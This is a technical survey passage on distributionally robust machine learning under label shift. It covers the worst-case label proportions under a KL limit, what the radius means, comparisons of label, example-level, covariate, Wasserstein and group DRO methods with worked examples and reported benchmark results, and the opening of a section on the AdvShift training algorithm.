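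Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe a similar failure with two overlapping classes and a single threshold. Two thresholds are equally good at the least favourable mix. Neither balances the errors, but choosing between them at random does. They found this uncommon in practice and recommend a more flexible classifier over a random one.

For a model that outputs probabilities, the solution has a familiar form. Wei and colleagues prove that, for a loss such as cross-entropy and a ball centred on equal proportions, the best robust model outputs probabilities proportional to

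p(y|x) × g(y)/p(y)

where g is one particular mix in the ball. This is the same correction that applies to a known label shift. The ideal robust model is therefore the ordinary best model for one unfavourable class mix. The result assumes a model flexible enough to represent these probabilities, which a real network trained on limited data may not be.

### The exact adversary under a KL limit

For a KL ball, the worst proportions have a simple formula. Write L_y for the current loss on class y, and for any positive number t let

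π_t(y) = p(y) × exp(L_y/t) / Z, with Z = Σ_y p(y) × exp(L_y/t)

Each class's training share is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, and Z makes the results add up to one. The proportions stay almost unchanged when t is large, and nearly all the weight moves to the class with the highest loss as t becomes small.

To see why this is the worst case, take the logarithm of π_t and substitute it into the definition of KL. For every π, this gives

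Σ_y π(y) × L_y = t × [KL(π‖p) − KL(π‖π_t) + log Z]

If KL(π‖p) is at most r, the right-hand side is at most t × (r + log Z), because KL(π‖π_t) is never negative. It equals this bound only when π = π_t and KL(π‖p) = r. So the worst proportions are π_t, with t chosen so that KL(π_t‖p) = r.

A one-dimensional search can find t, since KL(π_t‖p) rises as t falls. When a single class has the highest loss, a suitable t exists for every positive r below log(1/p(worst class)). When r is at or above that value, the adversary can put all its weight on the worst class.

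In the example with losses 1, 2 and 4 and r = 0.01, t is about 8.94. The three factors are exp(1/8.94) = 1.118, exp(2/8.94) = 1.251 and exp(4/8.94) = 1.564. Dividing each by their sum gives proportions of about (0.284, 0.318, 0.398) and an average loss of 2.511.

The formula has several names in other fields. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) calls it a Boltzmann distribution with temperature t. In economics, *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) calls it the "familiar Gibbs (or exponential-tilting) representation" of the worst-case prior.

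### A counterexample that fails

Zhang and colleagues say in an appendix that the constrained problem does not have this exponential solution, and offer the example with losses 1, 2 and 4 as proof. They accept the formula for a related problem, in which a penalty proportional to the KL divergence replaces the fixed limit. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, prove an exponential formula for a penalised problem of this kind and show that the solution is unique.

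Their numerical solver returned proportions of (0.283, 0.322, 0.395) for r = 0.01. In an exponential solution, the logarithms of the weights must be spaced in the same ratio as the losses. That ratio is (1 − 4)/(2 − 4) = 1.5 for these losses, but the solver's answer gives 1.64, so they conclude that the true solution isn't exponential.

The counterexample fails only because the solver did not find the maximum. The reported proportions have a KL divergence of 0.0096, so they satisfy the limit, but their average loss is 0.283 + 2 × 0.322 + 4 × 0.395 = 2.507. The exponential solution satisfies the same limit and has an average loss of 2.511. The difference is small, and more than nine tenths of it arises because the reported proportions do not use the full limit. The solver probably stopped slightly too early.

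The appendix also tries to reconcile its claim with *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* by pointing out that two different distributions can have the same average loss. That is true in general but not at the maximum. If two different distributions both reached the maximum, the distribution halfway between them would have the same average loss and a KL divergence strictly below r. The loss could then be increased further, which contradicts its being the maximum.

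A second problem is that the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the divergence. The main text defines it so that the limit is KL(p‖π) ≤ r, but the proof of the algorithm's update uses KL(π‖p). The proof's direction is the usual one in DRO. Kuhn and colleagues use it in their survey, as does Kocuk (2020) in *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications*.

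Under the direction in the main text, the worst proportions have the form c × p(y)/(ν − L_y), where c and ν are constants, which is not exponential. For the example, this gives about (0.286, 0.315, 0.399) and an average loss of 2.512, so the reported proportions do not maximize the average loss in this direction either.

### What the radius means

To interpret a radius of 0.1 or 3, one has to translate it into class shares. Kocuk proves that the largest possible value of KL(π‖p) is the logarithm of one over the smallest training share. With 1,000 equally common classes, this is ln 1000, or about 6.9, which the adversary reaches by putting all its weight on a single class. With two equally common classes, the maximum is 0.69.

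With 1,000 equally common training classes, spreading the weight evenly over m of them gives a divergence of ln(1000/m). A radius of 3 therefore lets the adversary put all its weight on about 50 classes and none on the other 950. At a radius of 0.1, it could drop about 95 classes and spread its weight evenly over the rest.

The adversary can also raise one class's share and shrink the others in proportion, keeping some weight on each. The next table gives the highest share the class can reach at each radius, depending on its share of the training data.

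| Radius r | Training share 0.1% | Training share 10% | Training share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 14.5% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 26% | 72% |
| 1 | 22% | 69% | 100% |
| 3 | 53% | 100% | 100% |

The same figures apply to any set of classes that grows as a block. At r = 0.1, the hardest 100 classes in a balanced set of 1,000 can rise together from 10% to 26% of the data. Zhang and colleagues got their best ImageNet results with r = 0.1. That is only about 1.4% of the maximum divergence, but it allows a single class to become 37 times as common.

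The direction of the divergence greatly affects how far the label proportions can shift. If the limit were KL(p‖π) ≤ 3, one class out of 1,000 could reach about 95% instead of 53%, and with a radius of 0.1 it could reach about 10% instead of 3.7%. A radius copied from a paper that uses the other direction may therefore allow much larger shifts than intended.

Kocuk sets the radius as a fraction of the maximum and tests values from 0 to 25% on a stock-ordering problem. This makes the setting comparable across problems of different sizes, but it doesn't show which shifts are plausible. I think starting from a mix that the classifier must handle is more informative. For example, if the street camera must handle 30% pedestrians, r must be at least 0.154. With many classes, a few such scenarios would give a sensible minimum for r. The ball will also contain mixes that nobody had in mind, because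 the KL divergence treats all classes with the same training share alike.

### Groups other than single classes

The objective works for any division of the training examples into groups, not only a division by class, with π(g) and L_g replacing π(y) and L_y. The assumption is then that the proportions of the groups may shift but the distribution of examples within each group stays the same.

Merging classes makes the adversary weaker because it can no longer change the mix inside the merged group. If the classes with losses 2 and 4 become one group with an average loss of 3, the worst group loss falls from 4 to 3. Merging may be reasonable for classes that people often confuse, such as two similar breeds of dog, if their relative frequency will stay about the same.

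Splitting classes has the opposite effect. Wei and colleagues form a group for each combination of a label and an attribute, such as a kind of bird and the background of its photograph. Jo and colleagues give the example of the Waterbirds dataset, in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird, and then misclassify a waterbird photographed on land.

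An adversary that can change only the label proportions can miss a high error on a small group within one label. Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water, with a 2% error, and the other 5% are on land, with a 60% error. The average error for waterbirds is then only 4.9%. If landbirds have a similar average, changing the label proportions barely changes the overall error. Making waterbirds on land a separate group lets the adversary give more weight to the examples on which the model does worst.

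However, someone has to record the attribute, and using more groups leaves fewer examples in each, which makes the estimated losses less reliable. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training risk and true risk in which each class contributes its weight multiplied by a term that varies inversely with the square root of its number of examples. This term is ten times as large for a class with 100 examples as for a class with 10,000. An adversary that can move a lot of weight to small groups may therefore react mostly to noise.

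The range of a numerical target can be divided into bins. A model that predicts the length of hospital stays might use one bin for stays of up to two days, another for three to seven days, and a third for longer stays. Label shift then means that the bins change in frequency while the mix of patients within each bin stays the same. This is unlikely to hold exactly in the last bin, where an increase in long stays may also make the average long stay longer. If the loss is squared error, it is often much larger for long stays because they vary more, so the adversary may concentrate on them even when the model predicts them as well as possible.

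### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The most common objection to minimax classifiers is that they are optimized for conditions that will never occur. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of a direct marketing campaign. Suppose sending a letter costs €1 and each buyer who gets one brings in €10. In the worst case there are no buyers, so every letter loses money and the minimax solution is to send none. The campaign then can't make a loss, but it gives up all its potential sales.

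They instead minimise the maximum regret, which is the gap between a classifier's risk and the lowest risk achievable if the true proportions were known. In the marketing example, the regret is €9 for not writing to a buyer and €1 for writing to someone who doesn't buy. The resulting classifier selects many people to receive letters, including some who are unlikely to buy.

But for ordinary classification error, minimizing the maximum regret is the same as minimizing the maximum error if any class mix is possible. When all the examples come from one class, a classifier that knows this can always answer with that class and make no mistakes. The best achievable error is therefore zero for each single-class mix, so the maximum regret equals the worst class error. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide whenever correct decisions have the same loss for all classes.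 They can differ when the class proportions are restricted.

Limiting the uncertainty set is therefore the more general remedy. Gilet and colleagues tested it on data from 3,658 patients in the Framingham heart study, 15% of whom developed coronary heart disease within ten years. They started with a box containing only the training proportions and widened it in steps until it included the least favourable mix. As the box grew, the errors on the two groups became more equal, and the classifier identified more of the patients who went on to develop the disease. The worst-case error also rose, as expected with a larger set of allowed mixes. But the study did not report the error at the original 15%, which a hospital would need to judge how much accuracy it would lose in exchange for the protection.

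Xu and colleagues report both overall and worst-class error for a linear classifier on Covertype, a dataset with seven types of forest cover. Ordinary training had an overall error of 32.8% and a worst-class error of 51.1%. Using a separate cap for each class reduced the worst-class error by two points, to 49.1%, but increased the overall error by seven points, to 39.8%. This is a poor trade unless the worst class matters a great deal.

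Using the same cap for all classes gave a worst-class error of 50.4%. The paper reports the overall error for this method as 33.8% in one place and 40.6% in another. The lower figure would make the trade much better, but it may be a mistake. Giving all seven classes equal weight did not protect the worst class. Its worst-class error of 53.3% and overall error of 37.7% were both higher than those of ordinary training.

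### When a hard class dominates

A related objection is that some classes have high errors that no training can remove. ImageNet has two classes for maillots, a type of swimsuit, which probably helps explain why one of them was among the three worst classes in the ResNet-50 results. If the photographs in two classes were indistinguishable, the errors on the two classes would add up to at least 100%, so the worse one would be at least 50%.

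If the uncertainty set were the whole simplex, this would spoil the objective for the other classes. Once the two maillot classes reached 50% error, the errors on the other 998 could also rise to 50% without changing the worst-case value. The adversary would keep its weight on two classes where more training achieves nothing. A cap or a KL limit reduces the damage, because other classes keep some weight and improving them still lowers the objective. But the two maillot classes would still receive more weight than they should.

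Regret doesn't solve this either, for the same reason as before. A classifier that always answers "maillot" makes no errors on maillots, so the baseline for that class is zero. One could instead subtract the loss of a good reference model on each class, so that only avoidable errors count, but the result would depend on the reference model. If that model did worse on a class than it could have, the class would look inherently hard and get less protection than it needs.

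Merging the two maillot classes is simpler, and in this case probably right. The cause is less obvious for other high-loss groups, and may be wrong labels. Jo and colleagues point out that mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses, so methods that give more weight to high-loss examples give it to mislabelled examples as well as useful ones. Averaging over a whole class dilutes scattered labelling errors, but it doesn't help if the errors are concentrated in one small group. When Jo and colleagues placed label noise in minority subgroups, even an earlier method designed for noisy labels became substantially less accurate on the worst group. It is worth checking a sample of a high-loss group's labels by hand before giving the group more weight.

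## Adversaries over labels, examples and inputs compared

A label adversary must give every example of a class the same weight. In other forms of DRO, the adversary may weight each example separately, weight inputs without regard to their labels, or alter the inputs themselves. These rules determine which real changes the training prepares a model for.

### Three adversaries with the same cap

A reweighting adversary picks an importance weight r(x, y) for each input-label pair. A label adversary's weights may depend only on y. A covariate adversary's weights may depend only on x, which keeps p(y|x) fixed. Example-level DRO has neither restriction, so every training example can have its own weight.

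In the hospital with two age groups, the 1,000 training patients are 40 sick and 760 healthy young people, and 60 sick and 140 healthy old ones. If a model gives the correct risks of 5% for the young and 30% for the old, its cross-entropy loss is 3.00 on a sick young patient, 1.20 on a sick old one, 0.36 on a healthy old one and 0.05 on a healthy young one. The next table shows the highest average loss each adversary can cause if no weight may exceed five times its original value, which is CVaR at α = 0.2.

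| Adversary | Worst population | Risk for the young | Risk for the old | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | The training patients | 5% | 30% | 0.28 |
| Covariate, r(x) | Only old patients | none present | 30% | 0.61 |
| Label, r(y) | Half sick, half healthy | 32% | 79% | 1.01 |
| Example-level, r(x, y) | One fifth young, four fifths old | 100% | 37.5% | 1.14 |

Example-level DRO is often listed as a defence against covariate shift, but its adversary can also change p(y|x). Here it keeps all the sick young patients and drops all 760 healthy ones, so that every young person in the population is sick. The uncertainty set contains every covariate shift within the cap, so a low worst-case loss would also mean a low loss under any of those shifts. But the model must also be trained for populations like this one, which may reduce its accuracy elsewhere. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig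 (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, make this criticism of unrestricted adversaries in general. They argue that a useful uncertainty set must allow a single model to do well on all of it at once, which often means the set should contain only covariate shifts.

CVaR is one of two example-level sets that Levy and colleagues study. The other limits the χ² divergence, which measures the spread of the weights. With N examples and weights q_i that sum to 1, the limit is

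(1/(2N)) × Σ_i (N × q_i − 1)² ≤ ρ

If no weight reaches zero, the worst-case loss is the mean loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the losses. The ten losses in the earlier CVaR example have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.19, so ρ = 0.5 gives a worst case of 1.99. The example with the highest loss counts 3.7 times as much as before, and those with the lowest loss count 0.4 times as much. CVaR at α = 0.2 gives zero weight to the eight smallest losses.

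### Hard inputs and unlucky labels

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, work out the covariate adversary in detail. They assume that the training inputs are a mixture of two unknown subpopulations, and that the one of interest makes up at least a fraction α of the whole. Training then minimises the loss on the worst such subpopulation, with p(y|x) fixed. The objective is

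min over η of { η + (1/α) × E_x[max(E[ℓ|x] − η, 0)] }

This is the CVaR formula, except that it compares the threshold η with E[ℓ|x], the expected loss at an input, instead of the loss on a single example. The example-level version is larger unless the input determines the label.

A small regression problem in the paper shows the effect on training. The inputs x lie between −1 and 1, and 85% of them are positive. The target is |x|, plus a lot of random noise when x is positive. The model is a straight line through the origin, so it can't match both sides. Ordinary training gives a slope of 1, which suits the majority, with an average error of 1 on negative inputs and 0.8 on positive inputs. The example-level adversary mostly picks positive inputs where the errors are large because of noise that no line can fit. The covariate adversary averages over the noise before it compares inputs, and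 it is the only one of the three methods that finds a line that fits both sides reasonably well.

But E[ℓ|x] is hard to estimate because an input usually occurs only once. A class usually has many examples, so its average loss can be estimated accurately. If a class has 1,000 examples and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is only 1.3 percentage points. This difficulty doesn't arise in the hospital example because hundreds of patients share each age group, but with full medical records, no two patients are alike. If the loss on one patient is 3.00, the model may be wrong about such patients, or someone with a 5% risk may have happened to fall ill, and we can't tell which from a single label.

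Having several annotators label each photograph can help, because averaging the loss over their labels estimates the expected loss for that photograph. With n inputs and m labels for each, Duchi and colleagues bound the error of the estimated worst case by a term that shrinks with the square root of the smaller of n and m. Repeated labels can't be collected for patient outcomes, because each patient has only one.

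The alternative is to assume smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar expected losses. The adversary then has to give nearby inputs similar weights, so it can't pick out one unlucky patient from a group of similar healthy ones. In theory, this approach needs much more data as the number of features grows. With n examples and d features, the error term in the paper's guarantee shrinks at best like n^(−1/(d+1)). Halving it takes four times as much data with one feature and 1,024 times as much with nine. Duchi and colleagues report low worst-case losses even with many features and suspect that the guarantee is too loose. The method also needs a sensible distance between inputs and a limit on how fast the loss may vary with that distance. Without that limit, every distinct input can have its own weight, and the method becomes example-level DRO again.

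The assumption that p(y|x) is fixed can also be wrong. For example, data used to predict whether offenders will reoffend may include the type of crime but not income or location. If these hidden factors differ between groups, p(y|x) differs too. Duchi and colleagues add an extension for this case, with bounds that get looser as the hidden factors matter more.

One can also protect against changes in the distribution of a single variable, such as the country where a photograph was taken, assuming that the distribution of everything else given the country stays the same. If the variable is the class, the result is the CVaR over classes from Xu and colleagues. The label adversary therefore belongs to the same family, and each value of its variable occurs many times.

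### Example-level DRO and classification error

Example-level DRO has another problem besides noise. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove that, for classification error, example-level DRO favours the same classifier as ordinary training. Their theorem covers adversaries limited by f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the KL and χ² divergences.

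This is because the 0–1 loss has only two values. The adversary puts as much weight as it can on the errors, and since every error has the same loss, it doesn't matter which errors receive the weight. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the total error rate, so a classifier with a lower error rate on the training distribution also has a lower worst-case error. The exception is when the limit on reweighting is so loose that the adversary can put all the weight on errors. Classifiers whose worst-case error reaches 100% are tied under the objective.

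Suppose 80% of examples belong to a common class and 20% to a rare one, and compare two new classifiers, A and B.

| | Error on common class | Error on rare class | Overall error | CVaR over the worst half | Worst class error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Classifier B | 15% | 15% | 15% | 30% | 15% |

In 100 examples, classifier A makes four errors on the common class and six on the rare one, while B makes twelve and three. CVaR over the worst half lets the adversary double the weight of any example, so it doubles the weight of every error. This gives a worst-case error of 20% for A and 30% for B, so A is still ahead. The adversary treats errors in both classes the same, but the class of an error matters a great deal to someone who will use the classifier on a different class mix.

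A label adversary can't raise the weight of the errors alone, because raising the weight of the rare class also raises the weight of the 14 rare examples that A gets right. How much it can increase the error therefore depends on how the errors are spread across the classes. If the adversary can choose any class mix, B has the lower worst-case error. As the limit on the adversary is tightened, the preference switches from B to A at a KL radius of about 0.105, where the rare class can reach a 40% share and both classifiers have a 15% error. Hu and colleagues say their theorems hold because the weights of different examples are not tied together, and they recommend tying them by group. The groups can be classes, subcategories of a class such as types of flu, or the times and places at which people collected the data.

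For a χ²-type limit of moderate size δ, they show that the worst case over groups is

overall error + √δ × (standard deviation of the group errors)

For A, this is 10% + 10% × √δ. For B, it is 15% at every δ, because both classes have the same error.

The result for the 0–1 loss holds for any model and any amount of data. But neural networks train on a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, so Hu and colleagues add two theorems. The first shows that with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, the robust solution predicts the label that is best under the training distribution at every input to which the adversary gives weight. The second applies to finite data and limited models with two classes. Wherever the gradient of the example-level objective is zero, so is the gradient of the ordinary average of a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. Example-level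 DRO thus resembles ERM with a loss that is more sensitive to outliers.

Even under this last theorem, the trained classifier may differ from the one from ERM. A model with limited capacity may change considerably under a steeper loss, sometimes for the better. The pessimistic conclusion also does not extend to regression, where training and testing usually use the same loss. A steeper loss may then give real robustness, though outliers can still harm the fit.

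Hu and colleagues also compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. In one dataset, Adult, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. ERM had an overall error of 15.3% and a worst-case error of 30.4% over class mixes within the radius. Example-level DRO had almost the same errors, 15.4% and 30.4%. Grouping by class raised the overall error to 18.7% but lowered the worst-case error to 19.1%.

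The trade-off was less favourable on some datasets. On a set of satellite images, grouping by class raised the overall error from 25.2% to 32.2% without lowering the worst-case error. On handwritten digits, it raised the overall error by 2.7 points and lowered the worst-case error by 0.6. These tests measure robustness by the same kind of worst case that the method minimises in training, so they show that the method can work as designed, but not that real shifts take this form.

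### When the make-up of a class changes

The label adversary can change only the class mix, so robustness to it does not cover changes in the images within each class. Classifier B has a 15% error on each class, and therefore on every class mix, as long as the images within each class stay the same. Suppose 90% of the images in each class are daytime ones with a 10% error and the other 10% are night-time ones with a 60% error, which averages to 15%. If someone then uses the classifier only at night, the error is 60% on every class mix.

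As with the waterbirds photographed on land, training against the label adversary does not prevent this. A covariate adversary at α = 0.1 could choose all the night images if the model's features let it recognise them. Group DRO could do so if someone had recorded the time of day. But neither would help if the training set had no night images, because both only reweight existing examples.

### Moving inputs and doubting labels

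Wasserstein DRO can go beyond the training examples. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving its probability from place to place. One first has to set the cost of each move. Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, who study fault diagnosis in industrial machines, use

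cost of turning (x, y) into (x′, y′) = ‖x − x′‖ + κ × [y ≠ y′]

The first term is the distance between the inputs, and the second is a penalty κ for changing the label. With κ = 1 and an average budget of 0.1, the adversary could relabel a tenth of the examples, move every input by 0.1, or move one input in a hundred by 10. A low κ suits data with many labelling errors, while an infinite κ forbids label changes.

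Duchi and colleagues describe the version with an infinite κ as a way to consider shifts in p(x). The inputs do move, but p(y|x) can also change. For example, the adversary could make every sick patient slightly younger and every healthy one slightly older, which would change the risk at each age. p(y) must stay the same because no example can change its class. This version is therefore close to the opposite of the label adversary, which can change p(y) but not p(x|y).

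A small Wasserstein ball gives correspondingly poor protection against label shift. To raise the share of pedestrians from 10% to 30%, the adversary would have to turn a fifth of all images from cars into pedestrians. The label changes alone would add 0.2κ to the average transport cost, and the images would have to change as well. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue more generally that changing the mix of subpopulations can produce a distribution far from the training data by the usual distances, so small balls exclude it.

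There is another kind of robustness to covariate shift, for cases in which the new inputs are known but their labels are not. Liu and Ziebart, in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), fix the target's p(x) and let the adversary choose p(y|x). This may look odd, since covariate shift leaves p(y|x) unchanged by definition. But the learner doesn't know p(y|x) where it has little training data. The adversary may choose any p(y|x) that agrees with certain statistics of the training data, such as the average of each feature in each class. The best response has the form

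predicted probability of y ∝ exp( (p(x)/q(x)) × θ·f(x, y) )

Here p(x) and q(x) are the training and target densities, and θ·f(x, y) is the model's score for class y. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the inverse of the importance weight, so it makes predictions less certain where training data are scarce relative to target data. Suppose there are two classes and one scores 2 higher than the other. The model gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88% where the two densities are equal, 62% where the input is four times as common in the target as in training, and 50% where there are no training data.

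Importance weighting uses the same ratio differently, fitting the model mostly to the few training points with large weights, and its predictions can be very confident. Liu and Ziebart show that it is a special case of their method that assumes the reweighted training statistics also hold in the target. Without that assumption, their method protects against confident mistakes, but it doesn't give the right answers for inputs unlike anything in the training set. For example, a street camera that returned 50% for every night image would avoid overconfidence but be of little use.

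### Domains as groups

Many datasets combine data from several domains, such as hospitals, regions or years. Group DRO over domains treats each domain as a group and lets the adversary choose any mix of them. Since p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) may all differ between domains, changing the mix can change all three.

The set contains only mixtures of the domains in the training data. If old patients have a risk of 30% at one hospital and 50% at another, no mixture of the two gives them a risk of 60%. A third hospital where the risk is 60% is outside the set, so the training offers no guarantee for it.

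*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) includes tests on new target domains. In the Camelyon17 dataset, the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides, and the training and test slides come from different hospitals. Group DRO was 68.5% accurate and ERM 70.6%, a difference within the experiment's noise. On satellite images from later years than the training set, group DRO got 30.4% in the worst region and ERM 32.4%. Group DRO guards against new mixtures of the training domains, which did not help with new domains in either case.

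### Limiting how finely the adversary can choose

Group DRO needs someone to specify the groups, while example-level DRO lets the adversary single out any example, including a mislabelled one. Several methods seek a compromise by restricting the function the adversary uses to weight examples. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* uses a small network that takes the label and the main model's features as inputs, and a penalty limits how much information the network can use.

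The method assumes that real groups usually share a simple property, such as a water background, while randomly mislabelled images do not. The restricted network therefore can't select the mislabelled images without memorising each one. In experiments with deliberately added label noise, the method did better on the worst group than CVaR and another method that gives extra weight to high-loss examples.

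On the original data, it closed much of the gap between CVaR and group DRO without group labels for the training examples. The next table gives worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds contains images of birds on typical and untypical backgrounds. The task in CelebA is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few of the men are blond. The task in CivilComments is to identify toxic online comments.

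| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| Example-level DRO (CVaR) | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Restricted adversary | 86.3% | 80.9% | 68.7% |
| Group DRO with known groups | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

Michel and colleagues use a full neural network f as the adversary, often as large as the classifier, with weights proportional to exp(f(x, y)). Similar examples tend to get similar weights because the network's output usually varies smoothly. A KL penalty keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. A network that took only x as input would be a covariate adversary, and one that took only y would be a label adversary. The version in the paper takes both, so it can change p(y|x), even though Michel and colleagues prefer sets that contain only covariate shifts.

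The network adversary worked much better on text than on images. In one sentiment dataset, most sentences have an added "So," that goes with a positive label, and a classifier can learn to rely on it. ERM classified only 2% of the worst group correctly. Example-level DRO with a KL limit raised this to 28% and the network adversary to 51%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 87%. On Waterbirds, the network adversary reached 73.5%, barely above the 72.2% for the KL version of example-level DRO and well below the 85.6% possible with known groups.

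The two papers report opposite effects of CVaR on worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, CVaR lowered it from 68% to 45% in Michel and colleagues' experiments, whereas *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports an improvement from 71% to 75.5%. The CelebA results differ in the same way. Both papers used a ResNet-50, so the difference probably comes from tuning and model selection. The improvement in the second paper doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues' theorem, which allows a limited model trained on cross-entropy to change. It does show that one can predict little about example-level DRO from the objective alone.

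### Changing the groups as well as their proportions

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the distribution within each group stays fixed. It puts a Wasserstein ball around each group's data distribution, and the adversary chooses both the group proportions and a harmful distribution from each ball.

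They tested this on the Adult data, with six groups formed from race and income. Income is the label, so these groups subdivide the two classes. The training sample had equal numbers at each level of education, while the test data kept the natural mix. On the worst group, ERM was 8% accurate, Wasserstein DRO without groups 3%, group DRO 56% and the combined method 61%. Knowing the groups therefore accounted for most of the improvement. The combined method's five-point gain over group DRO is less certain, because results varied by about four to six points between runs.

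The combined method had a clearer advantage when Konti and colleagues varied the education mix further. Its worst-group accuracy stayed between 60% and 63%, compared with 40% to 45% for group DRO. However, the comparison used the best-performing penalty for each method that had one to tune, and group DRO had none. In the first test, the best penalty on movement was also the smallest they tried, 0.0001, which puts almost no penalty on moving an input. The 100-step limit on the search for harmful inputs probably restricted the adversary more than the penalty did, so it is hard to say how large a shift the model was trained for.

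Hernandez and colleagues also use one Wasserstein ball per group, where the groups are industrial sites that can't share their data. Unlike group DRO, their training objective keeps the weight of each site fixed, so the adversary can alter the data within a site but can't shift weight towards the site with the highest loss.

Other methods mix only the relation between input and label. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) assumes that the target's p(y|x) is a mixture of those in the training domains, and lets p(x) differ from that of every training domain. Unlabelled target data supply p(x), so the adversary chooses only the mixture. With the two hospitals above, the adversary could set the risk for old patients anywhere between 30% and 50%, whatever the mix of ages at the new hospital.

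Kim and colleagues start from the same kind of mixture but also let the target inputs move within a small Wasserstein ball. The first paper assumes far more unlabelled target data than labelled training data, so p(x) is well known. Kim and colleagues are mainly interested in cases with very few target inputs, which may represent the target badly. When there is only one training domain, they draw random subsamples from it and treat each as a separate domain. This can work if the data contain hidden subpopulations, since their proportions will vary by chance between subsamples, but large subsamples will mostly look alike.

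The table compares the main adversaries by what they may change, what they must leave fixed and what they need beyond ordinary labelled training data.

| Method | Adversary may change | Adversary must leave fixed | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label DRO | Class proportions, p(y) | Inputs within each class, p(x\|y) | None |
| Example-level DRO | Weight of each example, and so p(x), p(y) and p(y\|x) | The examples themselves | None |
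| Covariate DRO | Mix of inputs, p(x) | p(y\|x) | Repeated labels, or a distance between inputs and a smoothness limit |
| Classifier of Liu and Ziebart | p(y\|x), within the chosen training statistics | The target's p(x) | Training and target densities of the inputs |
| Wasserstein DRO | Inputs, and labels at a price | p(y), if the price is infinite | A distance between inputs and a price for label changes |
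| Group DRO over domains | Domain proportions | The distribution within each domain | The domain of each example |
| Restricted example weights | Weights that a simple function or a network can express | The examples themselves | A choice of function |
| Group DRO with Wasserstein balls | Group proportions, and data within each group | Nothing exactly | The group of each example and a distance |
| Mixtures of conditionals | p(y\|x), as a mixture over domains | The target's p(x), exactly or within a small ball | The domain of each example and unlabelled target inputs |

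## AdvShift: the algorithm and its image experiments

The exponential formula for the worst label proportions requires the current loss of every class. Computing these losses exactly takes a pass through the whole training set, and they change whenever θ does. Practical algorithms therefore keep a weight for each class and adjust these weights slightly after each minibatch, along with the network. AdvShift, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2021, does this under a KL limit. It builds on two methods that train for the worst group without such a limit.

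### Adjusting group weights during training

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced the usual update for group DRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Each step picks a group g at random, draws one example from it and computes the loss ℓ. Then it makes three changes:

1. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q × ℓ), where η_q sets how fast the weights change.
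2. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
3. Move θ against the gradient of ℓ, by an amount proportional to q_g.

The first change is called exponentiated-gradient ascent. Because each update multiplies a group's weight, the weight depends on the sum of all the group's losses so far. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 1 and 2, and η_q is 0.1. In each round, where both groups come up once, the ratio of their weights grows by about 10%, so it reaches about ten to one after 23 rounds. If the losses never changed, nearly all the weight would end up on the group with the higher loss. In real training, the extra weight makes the network improve on that group until another group has a higher loss.

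The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) first describes a simpler form of group DRO, which repeatedly finds the group with the highest loss and trains only on that group. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which also picked the worst group at every step, was unstable under some settings. Changing the group weights gradually avoids such abrupt switches. For minibatches, *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, describes a version that averages the loss over each group's examples in the batch before taking the exponential. This average is undefined for a group with no examples in the batch.

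Having many groups also weakens the theoretical guarantee. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues bound how far the worst-group loss can be from its lowest possible value. Their bound shrinks like 1/√T over T steps but grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Going from 5 groups to 1,000 makes it more than 200 times larger, so the same guarantee would take more than 40,000 times as many steps. Actual training may not slow down that much, but the main experiments used only four or six groups, and the largest, on CelebA, used 64. With 64 groups, accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used only those four.

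In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) arrived at the same kind of objective from a different problem. Federated learning trains one model on data that stays on many phones or other devices. Phones that are often online and charging take part more, so the training data may not reflect how people use the model. Mohri et al. therefore minimise the loss under the worst-case mixture of data sources, or domains.

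The additive update increases each domain's weight by a step size times its loss, then projects the result onto the nearest allowed set of weights. From equal weights on three classes with losses 1, 2 and 2, a step size of 0.1 gives (0.267, 0.367, 0.367). The exponential update gives a similar result, (0.311, 0.344, 0.344).

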